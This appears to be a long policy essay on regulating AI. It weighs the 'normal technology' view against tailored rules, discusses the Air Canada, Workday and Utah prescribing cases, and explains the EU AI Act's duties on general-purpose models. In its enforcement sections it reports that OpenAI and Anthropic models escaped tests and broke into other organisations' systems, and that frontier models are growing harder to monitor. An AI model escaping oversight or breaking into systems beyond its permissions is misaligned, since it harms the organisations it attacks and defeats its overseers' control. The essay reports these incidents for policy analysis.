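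Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence for his view, since its skill at breaking into computers came from general progress in coding and reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that powerful technologies have always had effects nobody predicted, and that this is a reason to prepare for harm from any source. But an agency can at least test for dangers that earlier models have revealed, which now include hacking.

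Less comfortingly, Thompson also counts as normal the early chaos that new industries usually go through before safety rules arrive, as American coal mining and meatpacking did. Musk had told the governors that this was bearable for cars and food but not for AI. Even if AI is a normal technology, it would be terrible to wait for an engineered pandemic before making safety rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the public can get models at most a few months behind the best ones, so nonproliferation can delay access by only a few months. But the value of a delay depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need ten weeks to install the repairs. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to ten weeks to use it. If defenders get it three months early, they can finish the repairs before attackers start. A three-month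 head start helps very little if the repairs take two years, or if nobody pays the hospitals to make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this. They oppose delay as the main defence, but they write that testing before release, done well, could help by "giving defenders more time". A delay and a programme of repairs work better together than either does alone, and each new model would need another delay.

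Resilience needs new laws, money, early-warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and their most awkward admission is that the federal government is not known for doing these things well. They call its record on resilience "underwhelming". A year earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan had answered a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience "the most neglected component today".

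This weakens the case against restrictions, because without a restriction, even a flawed one, society may have to rely on defences that nobody has built. But a government that cannot organise repairs might also run a licensing agency badly. One agency is still easier to organise than thousands of hospitals and schools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see this as part of the appeal of acting against a few companies. They warn that governments that keep neglecting resilience will end up taking harsher and less effective measures.

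### The rules they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor favour many duties specific to AI developers. They support transparency requirements for high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and auditing. They also want legal safe harbours so that outside researchers can test a model's safety without fear of a lawsuit. The 2025 essay describes several of these as "no regret" policies, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. Even the best-known opponents of treating AI as exceptional therefore want some tailored rules.

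In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Paul Ohm reads Narayanan and Kapoor as objecting only to overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He likes the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That seems right for forecasts of superintelligence, but it is less persuasive for an ability such as hacking, which government testers have already measured. Ohm also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and pay too little attention to the few companies and investors that stand to gain the most power from AI.

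Others agree that AI is a normal technology but conclude that it needs more regulation. In his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argues that governments should apply the tools they have used on other industries. One of his targets is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the market.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go further and ask Congress for a new expert agency. Programmers speak of technical debt when shortcuts make every later change to a program harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the government builds up a similar debt whenever it applies laws written for other purposes and industries to a new technology. They regard extending old law in this way, as Easterbrook preferred, as the shortcut that creates the debt.

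Comparing AI with other technologies can even lead to a case for licensing it. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI wants governments to approach it like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation. Both are normal technologies, yet a company needs official approval before it can sell a new drug or put a new airliner into service.

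## How far ordinary law reaches: four examples

An airline's chatbot, unlike a new airliner, needs no official approval. But when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a legal rule much older than chatbots was enough to make the company pay.

### A refund from Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares for a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It suggested that he could travel on an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, it also linked to an Air Canada page that contradicted this. The airline refused the refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the link led to the correct information.

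Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which the law firm Lerners breaks into five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, tell him something untrue or misleading, and do so carelessly. The customer must rely on the statement and suffer a loss as a result. In February 2024 the tribunal found all five and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to the lawyer Kirsten Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

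The rule does not mention AI, and the tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably an older, simpler kind of program. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier cases had dealt with automated tools whose output somebody had programmed in advance. Air Canada tried to make the technology relevant. The tribunal read its defence as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website.

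This case was easy because Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him, which company ran it and how much he had lost. Many people who lose out because of a computer's decision know none of these things.

### Job applicants against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

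The laws against discrimination in hiring don't mention software, but they apply mostly to employers, and Workday was not hiring these applicants itself. In 2024 Rita Lin, the federal judge in the case, let it continue on the theory that a company that screens applicants for employers may be acting as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she held that California law could cover people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it, because Workday had allegedly screened them from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she let the plaintiffs argue that the software picks up indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

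Lin has so far adapted old law to a new kind of intermediary without a new statute, much as Dickinson would like judges to do, but proving the case is harder. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and on 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. The suit challenges three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says the plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and to nearly 500 that had not, and that they report the same rejection or silence from both. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

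These are one side's claims, but they show what evidence the plaintiffs need. Suppose a feature recommends 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 and 200 of every 1,000 over 40. That gap would be a good start to a case, but calculating it requires each applicant's age and score. Workday says the data the plaintiffs have obtained contain no ages. Individual applicants know even less, since they can't tell from a standard rejection letter whether software screened their application. More than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys, yet there have been few lawsuits. Experts told Reuters that applicants not knowing about the tools may be one reason.

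A duty to tell applicants when AI has scored them, and to keep the scores, would make discrimination much easier to prove without changing its definition. Herbosch recommends this general approach in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. He finds that AI's unpredictability and opacity strain both discrimination law and liability law, and he proposes narrow duties, such as documentation, that build on existing law. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. AI isn't the only reason for the delay, since large employment suits are slow anyway.

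### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Ordinary law was too strict for AI that prescribes medicine. Anyone who practises medicine in Utah needs a licence, and software can't hold one, so existing law was enough to keep the product off the market. In October 2026 the state relaxed its rules for one company.

Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay a $4.99 subscription and upload photographs of their faces, which an AI system analyses before recommending a treatment. The system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. It must block or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

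The state requires two physicians to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500 patients, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them. To reach that stage, the system's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95 per cent of the time, and it must never miss a warning sign that should have stopped it. Later, doctors check a sample of at least a tenth of cases each month. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to full review.

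Staged review of this kind finds common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 500, doctors would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients, and about a 70 per cent chance among the first 600. That may be acceptable for acne creams, especially as Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but not for a drug that could kill. The state office is likewise less willing to test uses whose possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

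Utah's medical licensing board has been less comfortable with such pilots. In an April letter, it urged the state to suspend an earlier one, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. However, board members helped develop the acne pilot, which is only two months old and has so far produced little evidence for or against it.

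The licensing law applied to AI without mentioning it, but the exemption had to be written for AI, and it covers one company's product for one period. Special rules for AI can therefore loosen the law as well as tighten it. Utah's exemption still depends heavily on ordinary law. Patients can sue for malpractice, every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, and the company must insure itself against the AI's mistakes or set aside money for them.

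### A suit to halt frontier development

In the most ambitious attempt to use ordinary law, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

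California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, whatever technology is involved. A judge can forbid a practice that a company has only proposed, so ordinary law can sometimes prevent harm before it happens.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so the risk of a future catastrophe is not enough by itself. An advocacy group can sometimes count the money it spent countering a practice as a loss, so Public Citizen may meet this requirement. A judge would then have to decide whether building frontier models is unfair. One test that California courts use weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. This is manageable for a hidden bank fee, but for frontier models the judge would need some estimate of the chance of disaster, on which experts disagree widely.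 An executive's warning about future systems is weak evidence about the model the company is training now.

If the suit succeeded, the court's order would have to specify which models are too advanced, how to measure this, and when development could resume. The judge would in effect have used a statute that doesn't mention AI to write a tailored rule for five companies, with no expert staff to revise it and no power over developers outside the case. The suit is three weeks old and seems unlikely to halt development, but if it survives the first motions, the companies could be forced to hand over documents about the risks they foresaw.

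### Why general-purpose models are harder

Ordinary law worked best for Moffatt, who could show a loss, how the technology was used and which company had used it. Mobley and the other applicants can name the company but have trouble showing what its tool did to them. Public Citizen objects to models before anyone has used them.

Workday's tools do one kind of job. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, the published version of the 2025 paper on predictive and generative AI, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why general-purpose models are harder to govern than such task-specific systems.

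First, the uses of general-purpose models have no common purpose. Software for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raises similar questions about fairness and explanation, so one law can sensibly cover all three. A general-purpose model may write a children's story with unsuitable content, a legal document with invented facts, or a program with security holes. These uses share little except the technical properties of the model, such as its training compute. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules on the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

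General-purpose models are also harder to test. The developer of a hiring tool can hold back some past applications, run the tool on them and compare its predictions with what happened, and another tester can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no such test, and its scores on general benchmarks poorly predict how it will perform after a customer adapts it.

General-purpose models also raise questions in other areas of law, including copyright, defamation and the control of biological weapons. Each area has its own experts, who approach risk differently. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working on tests for fair use, while weapons inspectors try to prevent harm even when the evidence is uncertain. A single framework for AI could leave out the people who understand each problem best.

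Finally, responsibility is spread among more companies. The maker of a hiring tool often works closely with the employer, but a model's developer may never meet the company that adapts the model or the one that sells the result. This makes it harder to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, as tort law usually requires. Under American law, a component's supplier is mostly liable only if the component itself was defective. An engineer can check the brakes from a crashed car for defects, but once another company has retrained a model, it may be impossible to separate that company's work from the developer's, which makes a lawsuit longer and more expensive.

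Wang and colleagues still think that rules should mostly target uses and consequences. A rule that restricts one technique can push people towards a worse one. When the European Union restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky.

They accept rules based on a model's technical features only as a last resort. A technology-neutral rule must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the technical rule's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. Fake sexual images of real people are one candidate for such a rule, because a picture that takes seconds to make can spread before a court orders its removal. A law could require image generators to block these pictures. Help with biological weapons is another candidate.

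These conditions are sensible and sort the examples fairly well. Technology-neutral rules were practical for Air Canada and are at least workable for Workday, so neither case justifies a rule about models. The harm that Public Citizen fears would be severe and no lawsuit could repair it, but its plausibility is disputed. However, Wang and colleagues are too pessimistic about testing for specific dangers. A check on whether a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests has a clear target, and other testers can repeat it. SecureBio ran such a test on GPT-6.2 Astra and found a fault before release.

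### Knives and money laundering

In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas makes a stricter version of the argument, without the last resort. He holds that governments should regulate problems rather than technologies. The law forbids killing people with knives, he observes, but not making knives. Faults in ordinary software have done far more damage than AI, yet nobody seriously proposes one agency for all software. The nuclear regulator oversees programs that run reactors, and the aviation authorities oversee those that fly aircraft. Arkoudas wants the same for AI, and he objects even to the European practice of sorting AI systems by their general level of risk.

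This is a more demanding position than leaving everything to lawsuits, since flight software has to meet its standards before it carries passengers. But knives are an awkward example, because Britain forbids shops to sell most knives to anyone under 18 and bans some types, such as flick knives, altogether. Arkoudas also undermines his case with an example showing that a rule can address the right problem and still be a bad rule. The rules against money laundering address a harm and apply to cash and cryptocurrency alike, which is how he thinks rules should work. Yet he cites research finding that they affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

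Some of his evidence is also weaker now. He argued that a model stops learning when its training ends, but models now improve at a game with practice. His better argument is that even if AI's abilities are unique, it does not follow that governments should regulate it more heavily.

### The sandwich shop

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, asks instead on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, why AI is so much less regulated than other risky products. She cites the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that AI is less regulated than an American sandwich shop, and wonders whether it should face at least as many rules as paroxetine, an antidepressant. The usual objections to regulating AI are that technology mostly does good and that governments may regulate it badly. These apply to nearly everything, so they can't explain why AI in particular is regulated less.

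Grace guesses that AI escapes regulation because it runs on computers. People feel that information should be free and that regulating arithmetic is absurd. Grace likes this freedom, which lets her publish a blog without a permit, but she thinks the feeling misleads people once calculations start to change the physical world. She asks whether governments would react the same way if companies were breeding new organisms that could already match people at many tasks.

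One reader replied that banking now happens largely online and is still among the most regulated parts of the economy. He thought AI was lightly regulated because it was new. An example from Utah supports his first point. Nolla needed a signed agreement with the state, and two physicians to check its work, before its software could prescribe an acne cream. But a general-purpose chatbot can recommend the same cream without anyone's approval, though it can't prescribe it. So Grace's comparison is much fairer for models than for their regulated uses. It doesn't prove that models need their own law, but opponents of such a law still have to explain why a product with known dangers should reach the public without the checks that medicines get.

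### Exceptionalism as a shield

Many critics of the AI companies, often on the political left, agree with Brooks that AI should not be treated as exceptional, because they fear that such treatment lets the companies escape ordinary duties. Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argues that technology companies cultivate a myth of the "unprecedented" to avoid accountability. The myth makes AI seem too new and too broad to regulate, which gives the companies a reason to delay product liability. She grants that the scale and speed are new, but says that fraud, harassment and false information are not.

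Barrington would regulate AI by industry, so that nuclear rules would cover AI in nuclear plants and pharmaceutical rules would cover AI that discovers drugs. She points out that the Federal Communications Commission banned robocalls with AI-generated voices in 2024 by interpreting a 1991 statute. She also cites the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent, which applies to both real and AI-generated pictures.

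Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) go further in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, arguing that "AI" does not refer to any unified class of technologies, so policies meant to govern it are bound to fail. In their view, company leaders' warnings of catastrophe work as marketing, because saying a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is very powerful, and talk of autonomous machines draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. Like Barrington, they want governments to reuse existing regulation.

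Air Canada's defence is a small example of what these critics fear, since it would have left nobody responsible for the chatbot's promise. But a company can try to avoid responsibility without claiming that AI is exceptional. Workday makes an ordinary argument about who acted for whom when it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Ordinary law has gaps too, and companies can exploit them more easily when there is a long chain of suppliers.

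The theory about marketing is less convincing, because a company may profit from a warning that is also true. The warnings can also hurt the companies, now that Public Citizen is using them against the companies in court. A rule does not need a coherent definition of "AI" if it applies to one measured ability, as the American testing order of June 2026 does.

The critics' practical worry is easier to address, because special duties don't have to replace ordinary ones. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, consumer protection law still applies when a business uses AI, and the state's agreements leave patients free to sue. A law on frontier models could include a similar clause, so that a company that passed every required test could still be sued for harm its model caused.

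## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is roughly a law of this kind. It puts special duties on companies that develop models and leaves people's existing rights to compensation in place. But the Act began as a law about uses of AI. The duties on model developers came later, and three of the EU's largest governments tried to stop them.

### From uses to models

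The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their general behaviour. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending, marking exams and controlling borders, and it required chatbot makers to ensure that users were told they were talking to a machine. It put almost no requirements on other uses. A system's category depended on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its maker specified. The same statistical method could therefore be high-risk in software for ranking job applicants but not in a film recommender.

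A general-purpose model has no intended purpose. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, which could write advertisements, summarise contracts or sort CVs. If a small firm had built a hiring tool on it, the firm would have had to meet every high-risk duty, including checks on training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had almost no duties. Treating the model itself as high-risk would have been no better, because OpenAI would have had to meet the standards for hiring software even for customers who only wanted advertisements.

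In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' talks, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the AI Act unless somebody sold them for a use the Act covered. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed to extend some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and to settle the details later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of "foundation models", an older name for roughly the same thing.

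That November, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules on models. They argued in a joint paper that the Act should govern applications of AI, because the risks lay in how AI was used and not in the technology. This was close to Brooks's argument of 2017. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. They also had companies to protect, including Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were among the few European firms trying to compete with OpenAI and had both lobbied against the rules.

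Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The duties on models stayed binding, but the heavier ones applied only to the most advanced models, and companies could follow a code of practice to show that they complied. A code without penalties would have left the developers' customers, many of them small European firms, responsible for faults they could not find, although the three governments were right that most harm arises when somebody uses a model.

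### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of tasks and can form part of many products. A company can't easily tell from this whether it is covered. The Commission thought it impossible to list the abilities that such a model must have, so it chose a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a written description.

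The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that does only one job, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather, does not count as general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below the threshold does count if it is unusually versatile. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

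The company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is its *provider*, wherever it has its offices. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

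Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, on the reasoning that anyone can inspect the model. It must still meet the two duties on copyright and training content, because published parameters reveal little about where the training data came from. Under the Commission's strict reading of "free and open-source", a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.

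### The line at 10^25 operations

Some models carry what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The term covers risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread through the many products that use them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

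Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the Act as of July 2026, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

A developer can estimate the figure with a short formula. For large language models of the usual design,

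training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

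Suppose a company trains two models on the same 20 trillion tokens. The smaller has 50 billion parameters, so its training compute is about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24. The larger has three times as many parameters and needs three times the compute.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 150 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
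| Training compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Above 10^23, so probably general-purpose? | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25, so presumed to carry systemic risk? | No | Yes |

The company must make this estimate before the main training run starts, because it has to reserve the computers in advance and so knows roughly how much computing power it will use. The rules allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

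The company must also keep counting the compute it uses on the smaller model. If it later uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve that model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and it has to notify the Commission about that one too. The count includes the compute it uses to generate private training data, even data it throws away. It leaves out failed experiments and safety tests. It also leaves out the training of a larger "teacher" model from which a smaller one learns, so a small model can gain some of the teacher's ability without the teacher's compute being added to its total. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it has to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

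### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must send its arguments with the notification and carries the burden of proof. It could submit actual or forecast test results to show that the model is well behind the best current models. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 might now qualify as an exception.

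The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. This is sensible, given that researchers removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models for about $200. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

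The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model's abilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models, using criteria that include its size, its test results and how many businesses and people use it. The smaller model in the example could therefore have the same duties as the larger one. Its provider could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

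Some customers retrain a model so heavily that they produce something new. Under the guidelines, a customer normally becomes a provider if its retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the larger model in the example, a third is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as it took to train the smaller one. The Commission acknowledges that few customers come near that. The rule spares small firms that adapt a model for their own trade from a provider's obligations, but it also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards with little compute.

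The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and test the model, but it does not need a licence and can release the model when it chooses. The Commission may ask questions or demand changes afterwards.

### The code of practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying how. The code of practice gives the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code is a stopgap until European standards bodies produce formal standards.

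Companies that sign the code of practice can expect the Commission to check mainly whether they follow it. Other companies have the same duties but must show in some other way that they meet them. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

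That accusation is partly right, because a code is not wholly voluntary once refusing it brings closer scrutiny. But companies did refuse. Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Meta declined and complained that the code restricted innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed, which found no Chinese companies on the list. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests France and Germany had defended in 2023, both signed the whole code. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for the one chapter.

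### What the simplification package delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the Act easier to apply. The Commission said that consultations with companies and others that year had revealed problems in applying the law. Standards for high-risk systems were late, and national governments were also behind schedule. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

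The final version postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts or medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over model providers. As a result, the rules for general-purpose models, which three governments tried to keep out of the law, now apply before the high-risk requirements that the Commission originally designed. An employer in Paris can still use software to rank job applicants without meeting the high-risk requirements, but the company that made the underlying model must already meet its own obligations.

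The amendments also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The Office had sole authority over general-purpose models from the start, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It now also supervises products that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still handle most other supervision. The Office's broader role partly addresses the problem that each industry's regulator sees only the uses within its own field.

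### Enforcement so far

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that in July the Commission adopted procedural rules for testing models, which cover access through the programming interfaces that customers use.

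The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, describes a change of tone in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the supervisors very cooperative until then, but in these letters they assumed that companies had already prepared their documents. They also asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

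By then the AI Office had a harder case, because that summer OpenAI and Anthropic models had got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told providers to fix the problems in their own operations and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

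In October the Commission sent both companies requests about the break-ins after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

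Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months after its powers began, the Commission has publicly asked many questions but has not announced a fine or a recall.

### Does the Act reach a test that goes wrong?

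The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covered the break-ins.

The Commission's guidelines suggest the opposite. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until people stop using it, and they expect the provider to assess its risks throughout. They also count a cyberattack related to the model as a serious incident that the provider must report. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

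The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that a company plans to offer customers than for one it never meant to sell. Testing a model before release is part of preparing a product that the Act plainly covers. The exemption does seem to apply to a model the company never meant to sell, unless the company also relies on it internally to provide a service, which the guidelines treat as putting it on the market. Nobody can be sure until the Court of Justice decides. If the companies win, the European rules will not cover accidents during testing, and the American review has much the same gap.

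### Access to Mythos

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission had no enforcement powers yet and had to negotiate for access. On 1 June it confirmed that it had reached an agreement, though the terms were not fully clear. PPC Land (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic told the Commission that the company needed consent from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. OpenAI had given the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

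The Commission can now demand access instead of asking for it, but only to models covered by the Act. A company that keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe may have no obligations to the Commission, even though the model could still find flaws in software European hospitals use. The United States could also object. It imposed export controls on Mythos eleven days after the Commission announced its agreement.

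### Who can test, and who pays

The European Commission defends the duties by arguing that companies that build on a model cannot make safe products, or meet their own obligations, unless the model's developer understands it and shares that knowledge. This is persuasive for dangers that are present in every product built on the model. A firm that builds a hiring tool has no reason to test whether the underlying model will help someone make a virus, and it probably would not know how.

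The argument is less persuasive for the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues complained that rules on models tend to be broad but shallow, and the requirement to publish a summary of training content fits that description. The summary may help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles, but it is little help in predicting whether a hiring tool will reject older applicants.

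Critics also object that the duties apply before anyone has shown harm. The objection was strong in December 2023, because legislators had no example of a model doing large-scale damage. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened it, but they happened when the duties had been in force for about a year, so the duties alone did not prevent them. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the testing requirement is precautionary but fairly mild, since a company needs no permission to release its model and an elected parliament passed the law.

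It is hard to say whether the duties on general-purpose models are too expensive, because the best official estimate covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and was made before anyone had proposed duties on models. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for checking, which together come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price.

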